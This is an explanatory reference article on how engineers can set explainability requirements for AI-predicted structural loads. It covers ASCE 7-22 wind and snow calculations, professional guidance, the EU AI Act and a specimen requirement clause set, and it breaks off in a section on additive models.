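# Explainability requirements for AI load predictions in structural engineering

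## AI load predictions and why engineers find them hard to check

Structural engineers design buildings and bridges to withstand loads, which are the forces and pressures exerted by wind, snow, blast, earthquakes and other sources (called "actions" in the European design codes). The capacity of a beam, column or connection is the load it can carry before it fails, and a safe design keeps the capacity above the expected load with some margin. Engineers have traditionally taken loads from a building code or, for unusual structures, from a wind-tunnel test or a computer simulation. Machine-learning models, which fit a relation between inputs and outputs from many examples, now offer another way to estimate loads.

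Many AI models that predict loads are black-box models, meaning that a person cannot follow the route from inputs to output by reading the model. This is a particular problem for the responsible engineer and the checker. The responsible engineer, called the engineer of record in the United States, signs or seals the design and answers for it. The checker reviews the design independently of whoever produced it. Both need grounds for accepting or rejecting a load, and either may have an explainability duty, which is an obligation under law, professional rules or contract to give reasons for an AI output or for relying on it. A lack of grounds for judging a load can easily lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an output that the engineer should have rejected.

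### The code route to a load

In the United States, most design loads come from ASCE 7, a standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's list of loads covered by the 2022 edition (ASCE 7-22) includes dead, live, soil, flood, tsunami, snow, rain, atmospheric ice, earthquake, wind and tornado loads, but not blast loads (FEMA, 2022).

For wind on the roof of a low building the standard works in two steps, and GAF, a roofing manufacturer, reproduces both equations. The first gives the velocity pressure, which is the pressure carried by the moving air at roof height:

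q = 0.00256 × Kh × Kzt × Ke × V²

The second converts it into the pressure on a particular patch of roof:

p = q × Kd × [(GCp) − (GCpi)]

V is the wind speed in miles per hour, and the results are in pounds per square foot (psf). GCp is a pressure coefficient, the wind pressure at a point divided by the reference dynamic pressure of the wind, with an allowance for gusts. Negative values mean suction, which on a roof is uplift. GCpi is the equivalent coefficient for pressure inside the building.

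STRUCTURE magazine, a journal for practising engineers, gives an example that shows every step. The building is in Kansas City and has a mean roof height of 20 feet and a hip roof with a 35° slope. The example uses a 20-square-foot patch of the roof in Zone 3, one of the three zones into which ASCE 7-22 divides such a roof.

| Quantity | Value | Place in ASCE 7-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, V | 110 mph | Section 26.5, maps |
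| Height and terrain, Kh | 0.62 | Table 26.10-1 |
| Hills, Kzt | 1.0 (none) | Section 26.8 |
| Ground elevation, Ke | 0.97 (897 ft) | Section 26.9 |
| Wind direction, Kd | 0.85 | Section 26.6 |
| External coefficient, GCp | −1.82 | Figure 30.3-2G |
| Internal coefficient, GCpi | +0.18 | Table 26.13-1 |

The velocity pressure is 0.00256 × 0.62 × 1.0 × 0.97 × 110², or 18.6 psf. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 15.8 psf, the magazine's starting figure. The design pressure is then 15.8 × (−1.82 − 0.18) = −31.6 psf, an uplift of about 1.5 kilopascals, or about 630 pounds on the patch.

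Only the −1.82 takes work to find. The standard gives GCp as −3.00 + 1.00 log A for a 27° roof and −3.80 + 1.40 log A for a 45° roof, where A is the area of the patch. For 20 square feet, these equations give −1.70 and −1.98, and linear interpolation gives −1.82 at 35°. The previous edition, ASCE 7-16, used a different equation for the same part of the roof, 1.25 − 0.108 × slope, which gives −2.53 and a design pressure of −42.8 psf. The design suction for the same roof in the same wind therefore fell by about a quarter between the two editions, and anyone can trace the drop to the change in this equation.

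These steps remain transparent when software runs them. The online calculator that its vendor describes in *Wind Loads (ASCE 7-22)* follows the same steps, and the description gives the clause number next to the hill and elevation factors.

### What a trained model replaces

To train a model to predict the pressure coefficient, a developer first collects examples from wind tunnels, simulations or instrumented buildings. Each example pairs a set of inputs (the shape of the building, the wind direction, the position on the surface) with the measured or computed coefficient. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely match the examples. In a random forest, those numbers are thresholds in hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, and the forest's output is the average over the trees. XGBoost, a popular program of a related type, adds trees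 one after another, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. The model's training range is the set of input combinations that the examples cover. The trained model's output replaces either GCp in the equation above or the whole pressure.

The appeal of an AI model is that it can account for circumstances the code formula leaves out, such as the building next door, which none of the seven quantities in the table describes. *Making the Black Box Transparent*, a review of explainable machine learning in structural engineering by Zaker Esteghamati, Wang and colleagues, lists a study that used XGBoost to predict wind pressure coefficients on a high-rise with a low-rise neighbour, and another that predicted the aerodynamic force coefficients of high-rises. The other thirty-odd studies of whole structures in the review's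 table mostly predict structural response, damage or repair costs, and its survey of components and materials is largely about capacity. The literature on predicting loads themselves is much smaller than the overall number of papers suggests.

*Spatiotemporal wall pressure forecast of a rectangular cylinder with physics-aware DeepU-Fourier neural network* (2025) uses a neural network to forecast how pressure fluctuates over the walls of a simple block in a stream of air, then derives drag and lift from the forecast. The mean drag is close to the experimental value, and the spread of the lift differs slightly. However, the measured drag varies over a wider range than the forecast drag, which matters because designers care about the peaks.

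Two other kinds of tool predict loads differently. The first is a model trained on the results of a physical simulation, such as an airflow simulation, so that design software can get an answer in seconds without running the simulation itself. The model reproduces any errors in the simulation and adds its own. Engineers can also easily miss that they are using one, because a coloured map of pressures looks the same on screen whether the software solved the flow equations or predicted their solution.

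The other is the language-model assistant, a chatbot that recommends a load in prose. The number may come from a calculator the assistant ran, a document it retrieved, or patterns in its training text. The reply usually includes reasons and may also include a clause number. These reasons may not describe how the assistant produced the number, even though they read like the steps of a calculation.

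### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

American snow loads are the clearest case of machine learning behind a real design load, though most engineers who use them will never notice it. Most American weather stations measure only the depth of snow on the ground, not its weight, and the same depth can weigh very different amounts in a mountain snowpack and in a town where the snow comes and goes. Bean, Maguire and colleagues, in *The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, used a single random forest to convert depth to load across the whole country. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, the conversion relies on winter temperature, winter precipitation and distance to the coast. The team then fitted a probability distribution to the yearly maxima at nearly 8,000 locations and calculated the load that would give a roof the intended reliability. To estimate loads between stations,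 they used regional models built from smooth trends in elevation, temperature and precipitation.

Those maps give the ground snow loads of ASCE 7-22. Nucor Building Systems' *Engineering Tips* (2026), a manufacturer's note from January, reports that practice is now moving to them as the 2024 edition of the International Building Code replaces earlier ones, and that the new ground loads are 12% higher on average. An engineer in Baltimore who reads 60 psf off the map is using a number that a random forest helped produce.

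Trained predictors that give a new load for a particular project are harder to find outside research. *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (2025) cites published work on predicting wind, earthquake and traffic loads, but it illustrates the ethical problems of AI in practice with eight fictional cases, set partly in the present but mainly in the future. This suggests that there was little documented practice to draw on. It is unclear how much engineers use simulation stand-ins and language-model assistants for real design loads. Some use may go unrecorded, because an engineer who asks a chatbot for a snow load leaves no public trace.

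### What the engineer loses

If the checker of the Kansas City roof thinks the designer has misjudged the terrain, the effect on the load is easy to find. Terrain enters the code calculation only once, through Kh, so the checker can look up the value for the other terrain category, multiply, and see within a minute how much the load changes. A random forest may use terrain in thousands of thresholds, combined with different variables in each tree, so no single term gives its effect.

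Engineers also test a formula at its limits. The code wind pressure falls to zero when there is no wind and quadruples when the wind speed doubles. The suction is lower for a larger patch of roof, because a gust rarely pulls on the whole patch at once. It is worth testing a black-box model on the same cases, but correct results at ten points don't guarantee a correct result at an eleventh. A random forest also cannot return a load higher than the highest one it was trained on, because its output is an average of outputs in the training data. Bean and colleagues needed snow loads well beyond anything on record, so they extrapolated with an explicit probability distribution instead of the forest.

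The existing methods also have limits that an engineer can see. The roof equation above applies to buildings up to 60 feet high, and the standard states that limit. The online calculator does not offer some combinations of building type and method. The snow maps have "case study" regions, mostly high peaks far above any station, where the map gives no load and the engineer has to work one out. (In the older maps these regions covered large parts of eighteen states, as STRUCTURE magazine's *Snow and Rain Loads in ASCE 7-22* notes, and engineers found them a burden.) A trained model has no such limits unless somebody builds them in. If its training range stops at 60 feet, it will still return a coefficient for a 90-foot building, with the usual number of decimal places.

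Finally, engineers lose the ability to find a mistake. For example, ASCE 7-22 moved the directionality factor Kd from the velocity pressure equation to the pressure equation, but slides on the new edition from SPRI (2023), a roofing trade association, still show it in the velocity pressure. Either layout counts the factor once if used throughout. But an engineer who takes the velocity pressure from the slides and the pressure equation from ASCE 7-22 counts the 0.85 twice, and gets −26.9 psf for the Kansas City roof instead of −31.6. A checker can find this error quickly because the extra Kd is written in the calculation.

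If a black-box prediction is 15% too low, the checker cannot tell whether the cause is a gap in the data, a quirk of the fit or a batch of bad records. Bad records are common. Bean and colleagues removed about 653,000 daily snow observations by hand, of which nearly 94% were false zeros and about 5% came from stations with systematic unit errors. They found these errors by examining the measurements, which a checker who sees only the finished load cannot do.

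### The objection that code formulas are fits too

Naser (2025) argues in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* that engineers are holding machine learning to a standard they have never applied to their own codes. Many code equations came from regression on test results, adjusted by judgement, and their coefficients often have no physical meaning. Engineers accept them because they work, because the process that produced them was open, and because decades of use have built up what he calls "empirical inertia". A machine-learning model is also a statistical fit. If the old formula never described the mechanism, a new model need not agree with it, and the sensible question is which predicts better. Naser attributes engineers' reluctance partly to their training, which teaches them to reason from physical principles and leaves them comfortable with an equation, even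 an arbitrary one. He expects the next generation to be more used to these models, and explanation tools can already show to some degree how they work.

Naser's examples come from capacity and material strength, not from loads. One is Abrams' law, which relates concrete's strength to its water-to-cement ratio. He used a program to search for a better formula with the same single input. On normal-strength mixtures, the new formula explained 93% of the variation in strength, compared with 72% for Abrams' law.

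The argument extends fairly easily to loads. Nobody can say what the 3.00 in "−3.00 + 1.00 log A" stands for; it is where a line through wind-tunnel results fell after a committee had simplified the graphs for ease of use. The old snow provisions are a stronger example. They multiplied a 50-year snow load by 1.6 everywhere in the country, a factor that researchers had derived in 1980 from the average behaviour of eight sites. Everyone could read the factor, and it stayed in the standard for four decades, but Bean and colleagues cite later work showing that it was conservative in the mountains of Colorado and unsafe on the state's eastern plains. In Baltimore it produced 40 psf, where the new analysis gives 60.

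So a readable formula can still be wrong, but people can argue with it. STRUCTURE magazine records that Denver, Portland and Baltimore County had all replaced the national snow loads with their own before the new maps appeared. People dispute wind provisions too. In *Technical Aspects of ASCE 7-16*, Coulbourne explains to practitioners how new coefficients had roughly doubled the pressure on some parts of roofs, and adds that the committee was interested in simplifying the changes for the next edition. The committee did simplify them, which changed the −2.53 to −1.82.

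Another of Naser's examples is a machine-derived formula for the capacity of steel tubes filled with concrete. He writes that it outperforms the American, European and Australian/New Zealand code equations against more than 1,200 tests. His figures only partly support this. The formula's average prediction is closest to the tests, but the European and Australian/New Zealand equations both have smaller typical errors. The formula also subtracts terms that grow with the length of the column and then takes the absolute value of the total. For a tube 300 mm across with a 6 mm wall, ordinary steel (350 MPa) and ordinary concrete (40 MPa), the predicted capacity falls to zero at about 14.5 metres and then rises again, without limit, as the column gets longer. Anyone who reads the formula can see this and avoid using it for long columns. A black-box model with the same average error could have the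 same defect, but it would be found only if someone happened to test a long column.

The two kinds of model are therefore similar in origin but less similar in what has happened to them since. A developer cannot make a forest of several hundred decision trees short enough to read, but can make up some of the difference by publishing the model and its data, putting it before a committee and stating its training range. The snow study did most of this. Two steering committees oversaw the work or reviewed its results, the study sets out its procedure so that others can repeat it, and the map marks the places where it should not be trusted. The study could also cite earlier research showing that errors in converting depth to load hardly affect the final result as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, which is a good reason to tolerate an opaque step there.

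Naser's comparison also leaves out how many people check each number. Thousands of engineers read the same code load, compare it with the values for nearby towns and complain when it looks odd. When a model produces a new coefficient for one project, only the responsible engineer and the checker scrutinise it.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

They can get something to scrutinise in two ways. One is to use an interpretable model, whose structure is simple enough to show how each input affects the output. Examples include a linear regression, a small decision tree, and a formula found by a search program of the kind Naser used. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues divide this sort of transparency into three parts: whether a person could work the model by hand, whether it splits into pieces that can each be explained, and whether the fitting procedure is understandable.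 The wind equation does well on the first two. Its line for GCp passes the first easily but the second only just, because the 3.00 is unexplained.

The other way is to keep the black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains a prediction after the model has made it. The usual method in structural engineering is the Shapley value, which assigns each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. A post-hoc explanation approximates the model and can misrepresent it even when the prediction is sound. Writers in the field use the terms inconsistently, and some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

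Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across its whole range, for example that suction on a hip roof tends to grow as the slope steepens from 27° to 45°. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the model gave −1.82 for this patch of this roof. A code formula provides both, because the same equation shows the trend and gives the number. For a black-box model, the two take separate work, and a trend that holds on average may not hold at the patch of roof the engineer is designing.

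## Setting what must be explained, and to whom

An engineer may need the general trend, the reasons for one prediction, or both, depending on who will ask for reasons and what that person has to decide. An explainability requirement specifies in writing which output needs reasons, who must be able to give or follow them, in what form, and what happens to the load if nobody can. It should be set before anyone uses the tool, because once a load is in the drawings, an engineer with a deadline will be tempted to accept whatever explanation the software produces.

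### Who needs reasons, and for what

Five parties may have to judge a predicted load, at different times. The designer and the checker see it while the design can still change. The approving authority, such as a city's building department, sees it when the application is submitted. The client pays for the building and bears much of the cost of a delay or a repair. The later assessor is the engineer who, perhaps thirty years on, has to decide whether the roof can carry solar panels. The table lists their questions about the Kansas City roof, assuming that a trained model has replaced the code's coefficient of −1.82.

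| Person | Question this person must be able to answer | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Does this load suit this building, and why does it differ from the code value? | The inputs that moved the coefficient away from −1.82, and a physical reason for each |
| Checker | Can I confirm or refute the load without taking the designer's word for it? | A second route to the load, and the means to rerun the prediction with one input changed |
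| Approving authority | On what grounds does a load from outside the code's own procedure meet the code? | Comparisons with measurements on roofs of similar shape and height |
| Client | Which parts of the design rest on the tool, and who answers for them? | A page in plain words that names the responsible engineer |
| Later assessor | What load did the designer use, and does it still apply? | The load, the inputs, the model version and the surroundings it assumed |

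The later assessor is the hardest of the five to serve. Anyone with an old copy of ASCE 7 can recalculate a code load decades later, but a trained model may no longer run and its supplier may have closed. The load may also have changed, for example if the prediction counted on shelter from a neighboring building that has since been demolished.

*Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) gives a means-end framework for turning questions like these into a requirement. The end is what a particular person needs to know, and the means is the method that supplies it. Whoever sets up a system has to decide what to explain, to whom, how, and why. Love and colleagues insist that somebody specify the end in detail before anyone gathers evidence or builds the system, because until then nobody can judge whether an explanation method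 is suitable. An engineering firm will usually buy its software, so it has to specify the end before the purchase.

The person checking the roof needs one coefficient explained, so that they can catch an error before construction. Being able to rerun the prediction with a different terrain category serves this purpose well. It is more useful than a bar chart of Shapley values, which shows how much each input contributed to the prediction but gives the checker nothing to compare the prediction with.

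Love and colleagues also distinguish how a model produced an output from why the output should be true. Post-hoc methods such as Shapley values address only the first. Love and colleagues want two kinds of evidence for the second, a correlation and a mechanism that explains it. Suppose a model raises the suction on a low roof whenever a taller building stands nearby. Wind-tunnel data may show the correlation, and the mechanism might be that the taller building deflects faster air down onto the roof. A designer who has both can argue for the predicted load on a building that differs somewhat from those in the data, whereas the correlation alone supports the load only for buildings much like them.

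They then grade explanations by strength. The strongest rest on causes confirmed with field data or trials, and the next strongest on engineering rules or simulations. Explanations based on patterns in past data rank third, and they treat these as tentative and in need of human judgement and further validation. Unexplained suggestions rank last and are suitable only for low-stakes tasks or as placeholders. A requirement can specify the lowest acceptable grade.

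Their ranking of the evidence applies less well here. For construction, they rank live sensor readings first, past project records second, expert judgement third, and specifications, codes and contracts fourth. That order makes sense for their example of a vibration sensor under a crane. But a design wind load is based on a storm that may come once in several centuries, and a sensor on a five-year-old building has almost certainly never recorded one. Codes should rank higher here because they contain the extrapolation from ordinary weather to the rare storm.

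The framework comes from a literature review, and nobody has yet tested it on engineers at work. Love and colleagues concede that it remains abstract and may be hard to apply. In one of their illustrations, site managers interpret Shapley-based explanations correctly in only 60% of cases, but the paper cites no study for this figure, so it should not be used in a requirement. The four questions are still worth using because they take little effort and answering them requires the writer to name a reader and a purpose.

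### Grading the requirement by consequence

Explaining every predicted load in full would take more time than most projects have. ENGINEERS EUROPE, a federation of national engineering associations, set up a working group on AI in 2025. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by group members Cortis, Edman and colleagues, recommends matching the controls to the possible harm and describes three tiers.

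| Risk | Typical uses | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Improving clarity, formatting text, summarising non-critical information | Basic review |
| Medium | Drafting technical summaries, supporting preliminary analysis, organising project information | Review by a competent engineer, with cross-checks against known data, calculations or standards |
| High | Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements, regulatory compliance or formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceability to source data and assumptions, independent review |

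Verification here means checking that an output is correct, and validation means confirming that it suits its purpose. For a predicted pressure coefficient on a pitched roof, verification would catch a slope entered as 53° instead of 35°, and validation would catch that the model was trained on flat roofs.

The note contains no examples about loads, so placing them takes some judgement. A concept-stage wind estimate, which an architect might use to compare two tower shapes, is preliminary analysis and belongs in the medium tier. A competent engineer only needs to compare it with a quick code calculation. But people tend to keep using estimates beyond their original purpose. If the client uses the estimate to fix the budget or the size of the core, it has influenced a design decision and belongs in the high tier. A simple safeguard is to state in the requirement that nobody may carry the estimate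 into the detailed design.

A cladding pressure is high-risk from the start because engineers use it to size the panels and their fixings, and a panel that comes loose can kill someone in the street. The governing load on a main frame, which determines how strong the frame must be, is also high-risk because an error in it can threaten the whole building.

The three tiers therefore separate the concept estimate from the other two cases but do not separate cladding from frame. The Eurocodes have a finer scale that could. EN 1990, the head document of the series, sorts structures into three consequence classes by the deaths and financial losses a failure would cause, and it allows a member to be in a different class from the whole structure. It pairs the classes with three levels of design supervision: self-checking, checking by other people in the same organisation, and checking by a separate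 organisation. A firm could grade its explanations the same way. For ordinary cladding, a colleague of the designer would need to be able to follow the explanation, while an outside checker of a stadium's frame would also need access to the model.

### Explaining, verifying, disclosing and documenting

Professional guidance on AI contains four duties that are easily confused. Explaining the model means giving reasons for its output. Verifying means confirming by another method that the output is right. Disclosing means telling the client about the AI, and documenting means keeping a record. An engineer who calculates −31.6 psf by hand has verified a model's prediction of −31.6 psf without explaining how the model reached it. Even if an engineer can trace a prediction through every tree of a random forest, the predicted load may still be wrong.

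The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* covers all four to some extent. Firms should carry out risk assessments and repeat them at planned intervals, perhaps quarterly or annually, and a senior engineer should review any structural elements that AI designs. On explanation, the Institution asks whether a firm's engineers have the knowledge and training to understand the outputs and, "more specifically, how they produce them". It notes that civil and structural engineering degrees do not typically teach AI algorithms, and it suggests keeping such tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.

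Some of the Institution's advice applies closely to loads, although its examples of AI use don't include load prediction. It recommends planning for a tool's retirement, for instance when the second generation of Eurocodes replaces the first. If kept in use, a tool trained to reproduce ASCE 7-16 would still return −2.53 for a patch of the Kansas City roof where the current edition gives −1.82. The Institution also wants firms to be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects where its errors may have gone unnoticed. A firm can trace those projects only if it has recorded which model version produced which load.

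The guidance is intended to align with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and suggests that larger firms may want certification. Certification shows that a firm has policies, roles and reviews in place, but a checker cannot use it to find out why a coefficient came out at −1.82.

Surveyors have gone further and made their rules compulsory. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the professional standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), in force since 9 March 2026. The standard binds RICS members and regulated firms worldwide, but not structural engineers in general. Its "must" clauses are mandatory. RICS considers them in disciplinary proceedings and expects courts to consider them too.

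The standard applies when an AI output has a material impact on the service, as a predicted load would. The surveyor must decide whether the output is reliable and record that decision in writing. The record must include the assumptions, each main concern and the reason for it, whether anything could lessen the concern, and a conclusion on whether the output is fit for purpose. A named and qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. The firm must tell clients in writing, beforehand, when and for what purpose it will use AI.

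Under the heading "Explainability", a firm must also be able to give written information on request about five things:

- the type of AI system
- its basic ways of working and its limitations
- the checks the firm made before using it
- how the firm identifies and manages the risks
- the firm's decisions about the reliability of the output

None of these explains why the system gave a particular answer. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that AI outputs may not always be fully explainable. If a supplier will not describe the gaps in its training data, the firm must record the risk, but it may still use the tool. Surveyors therefore owe their clients reasons for relying on an output, and they can give those reasons even when the model is opaque.

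The clause that lets the surveyor check random samples when a firm produces outputs in high volume would need changing for loads. Suppose a façade has 2,000 panels, and the 40 at the corners take the highest suction. A random sample of 20 panels will miss all 40 about two times in three. A requirement for cladding pressures should name the governing panels and have the checker look at those.

Engineering New Zealand, the country's professional body for engineers, writes its AI guidance mainly about chatbots. It advises engineers to treat AI like a junior colleague, verify all key outputs, and record in the project files where and how they used AI. It also offers a worked guide to checking load combinations, the standard's rules for adding loads together, but checking combinations is a different task from predicting a load.

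| Guidance | Explain the model | Verify the output | Tell the client | Keep a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortis and colleagues | Engineers should know how such tools operate | Yes, formally where risk is high | No specific duty | Yes |
| Institution of Structural Engineers | Staff should understand how tools produce outputs | Review by a senior engineer | Yes | Yes |
| Pullinger and Rowlands | In general terms, on request | A written decision on reliability | Yes, in advance | Yes |
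| Engineering New Zealand | No | Yes | Consent before using AI on project data | Yes |

Cortis and colleagues write that engineers should approve only work they "understand sufficiently" and can justify from established principles, evidence and standards. This sentence is the hardest to interpret. On a strict reading, it rules out a load from any model the engineer cannot follow. On a looser reading, the engineer must understand the load and the justification for it, but not how the model works internally. The looser reading is closer to existing practice. Engineers accept pressures from a wind-tunnel laboratory without being able to build the instruments, because they know what the test measures and how it can go wrong.

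That reading works only when other evidence exists. If the checker can get a comparable load from the code or a test, the model's reasoning matters little. If the model is the only source of the number, as it may be for a roof beside an oddly shaped building, the engineer can justify the load only through the model. A sensible requirement is therefore stricter when an error would have worse consequences or the available independent checks are weaker.

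### Whether the law requires an explanation

Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues suggest that legal requirements such as a "right to explanation" may soon make explainable methods necessary for machine learning in engineering. The phrase comes from debates over European data-protection law, which gives people certain rights over decisions a computer makes about them. The most explicit version now in legislation is Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

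Two other articles concern the people who use the system. Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to over-reliance and being free to disregard its output. All of this would be useful to a structural checker. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the wording of either article.

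Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the compliance deadlines. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027.

A load-prediction tool could become high-risk by either of these routes. The Annex I route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product's conformity, as is typical for medical devices. Annex I as enacted in 2024 does not include the EU's regulation on construction products, and a building designed for a single site is not a mass-market product of this kind.

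Annex III includes critical infrastructure, which seems more likely to apply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft European Commission guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold. The system must be a safety component. It must be used in the "management and operation" of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heat and power utilities. And a government must have designated the organisation that uses it a "critical entity".

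An AI tool for choosing design loads might meet the first condition. Under the European Union's amended text, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and designing for a load that is far too low can cause a roof to collapse. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because the tool is used to design a structure, not to operate it, and few engineering consultancies are likely to be critical entities.

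In the European Commission's examples, an AI system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is high-risk because it helps prevent a collapse while traffic is using the bridge. The Commission does not consider a system that predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance to be high-risk if it is only one precaution among several. A tool that estimates the traffic load on a weak bridge in real time, so that the operator can close the bridge, could well be high-risk. The same model would not be high-risk if a consultant used it to choose the design load for a new bridge.

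So a design-stage load predictor falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the words "management and operation" are in the Act itself, so revising the guidelines would be unlikely to change this classification.

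The claim about a right to explanation does not hold for loads under the AI Act. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, and it expressly excludes those listed under critical infrastructure, such as the bridge operator's tool. Neither a driver turned back from a closed bridge nor the owner of a building whose cladding pressures came from a model could use the article to demand an explanation of the load estimate.

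Some lighter duties do apply to engineering firms. Any organisation in the EU that uses AI must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, although the amended wording does not require it to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Suppliers of chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Outside AI law, the Institution of Structural Engineers notes that many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design. The Institution leaves open whether a firm that uses AI to do the designing meets that requirement. Contracts, insurers and negligence law may also lead someone to demand reasons after a failure.

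### What building codes ask of an unusual method

A load predicted by a trained model must first be acceptable under the building code, and codes already have ways to approve methods they do not contain. The International Building Code, which most American jurisdictions adopt in some form, lets the building official approve an alternative design that satisfies the code's intent and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in strength, safety and similar qualities. The official can ask for test results or research reports as evidence. The code requires the official to give written reasons for a refusal, but it does not require the applicant to explain how a model works.

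ASCE 7 has a narrower exception for wind. If the standard's formulas don't cover a building's shape or site, for example because it stands in the turbulent wake of another building, the designer must use a wind-tunnel test or "recognized literature". The standard defines this as published research that the authority finds acceptable. A published model with published data might qualify, but a supplier's private model would be less likely to.

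In Europe, the first-generation Eurocode for wind, EN 1991-1-4, allows designers to supplement calculations with wind-tunnel tests and "properly validated numerical methods". A trained model is arguably a numerical method, so most of the dispute would be over what counts as "validated". Approving authorities on both sides of the Atlantic are therefore entitled to ask for evidence that the load is right. That evidence may include an explanation, which a cautious official faced with an unfamiliar model will probably request.

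Three general documents on explainability help with the wording of a requirement, though none is written for structural engineers or binding on them. NISTIR 8312 (2021), a report by the American standards institute NIST, sets out four principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The last principle, which NIST calls "knowledge limits", is the most useful for loads because it would stop a model from returning a coefficient outside its training range.

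The standard IEEE 7001 (2021) defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A firm could likewise define a level for each of its five readers. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods of explaining AI systems and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders. As a technical specification, it is less settled than a full international standard.

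### A specimen requirement

The specimen below is an illustration written for this reference, and no institution has issued or endorsed it. It concerns an imaginary XGBoost model that predicts pressure coefficients for the cladding of a high-rise beside a lower building. The fallback is a wind-tunnel test because the use is high-risk and the code formula does not account for the lower building. The 10% in clause 4 is a placeholder, and the responsible engineer would set the actual value.

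1. **Use.** The designer may use the model for external pressure coefficients on the cladding of this building. Nobody may use it for loads on the main frame.
2. **Limits.** Before purchase, the supplier must state the training range for building height, plan shape, wind direction, and the height and distance of the neighbour. The designer must reject any prediction outside that range.
3. **Designer.** For the panel with the highest suction in each zone of the façade, the designer must write down which inputs moved the coefficient most, in which direction, and what physical mechanism would account for it. A chart from the software does not meet this clause by itself.
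4. **Checker.** The checker must be able to rerun the model, and must vary the terrain, the wind direction and the distance to the neighbour. For the same panels, the checker must obtain a load by a route that does not use the model or its training data. If the two loads differ by more than 10%, the designer must account for the difference.
5. **Approving authority.** The application must include a comparison of the model's predictions with measurements on buildings that the developer kept out of the training data, and at least some of those buildings must have a close neighbour.
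6. **Client.** Before the designer uses the model, the client must receive one page stating what the model is for, what it leaves out and which engineer answers for the loads.
7. **Later assessor.** The project file must hold the model version, every input, every predicted coefficient and a plan of the neighbouring buildings. The final loads must appear on the drawings, so that an assessor can read them without the software.
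8. **Fallback.** If the designer cannot meet clause 3, or the checker cannot meet clause 4, the design must use loads from a wind-tunnel test. The client must agree to the cost and time of that test before the designer first runs the model.

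## Choosing a model whose workings can be read

The specimen requirement concerns an XGBoost model. Its third and fourth clauses are demanding mainly because nobody can read such a model. A firm could meet both clauses with much less work by using an interpretable model, so it should find out whether the job needs a black-box model before buying one.

### Trees and equations

A shallow decision tree is the easiest model to follow. The program that builds it tries many thresholds on every input, keeps the one that most reduces the error, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Bean and colleagues built a tree for their snow study before settling on a random forest. The tree fits on one page and predicts how dense the snow is, relative to water, at its yearly peak. The first threshold is a snow depth of about 43 inches. For shallower snow, the next is a mean temperature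 of 21°C in the warmest month. Every path ends at one of 29 leaves, which holds the average density of the training records that reached it, from 0.14 to 0.43. For 20 inches (508 mm) of snow and a leaf value of 0.25, an engineer multiplies 508 × 0.25 × 0.2048 to get a load of 26 psf.

A tree's drawback is that its prediction jumps at each threshold. If the neighbouring leaf holds 0.28, a site just across the threshold gets a load 12% higher. The jumps caused trouble when Bean and colleagues fitted probability distributions to the loads, so they averaged 201 trees into a forest, which is smoother but unreadable. A single tree also becomes unreadable as it grows. One in a 2022 study of wind pressures had 14 levels, enough for 16,384 leaves.

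Symbolic regression produces an equation. A program assembles thousands of random formulas from the inputs, constants, and operations such as addition, multiplication and powers. It scores each formula for accuracy and length, keeps the best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. It usually returns a list of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and the engineer picks one.

A snow formula that Tobiasson and Greatorex published in 1997 shows what an engineer can do with a short equation, however its authors arrived at it:

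load = 0.279 × depth^1.36

The load is in psf and the depth in inches. Zero snow gives zero load, and twice the depth gives about 2.6 times the load, which makes sense because deep snow packs down under its own weight. But a short equation can still give unreasonable results, as Naser's formula for steel tubes does for long columns. A search may also find several formulas that fit about equally well but disagree outside the training range, so someone has to choose between them on physical grounds.

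### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = constant + sum of one-input curves + selected pair terms

The constant is normally the average prediction over the training data. A pair term covers two inputs whose effects depend on each other. For snow on a roof, these might be slope and surface, because smooth metal helps a steep roof shed snow but makes little difference on a flat one.

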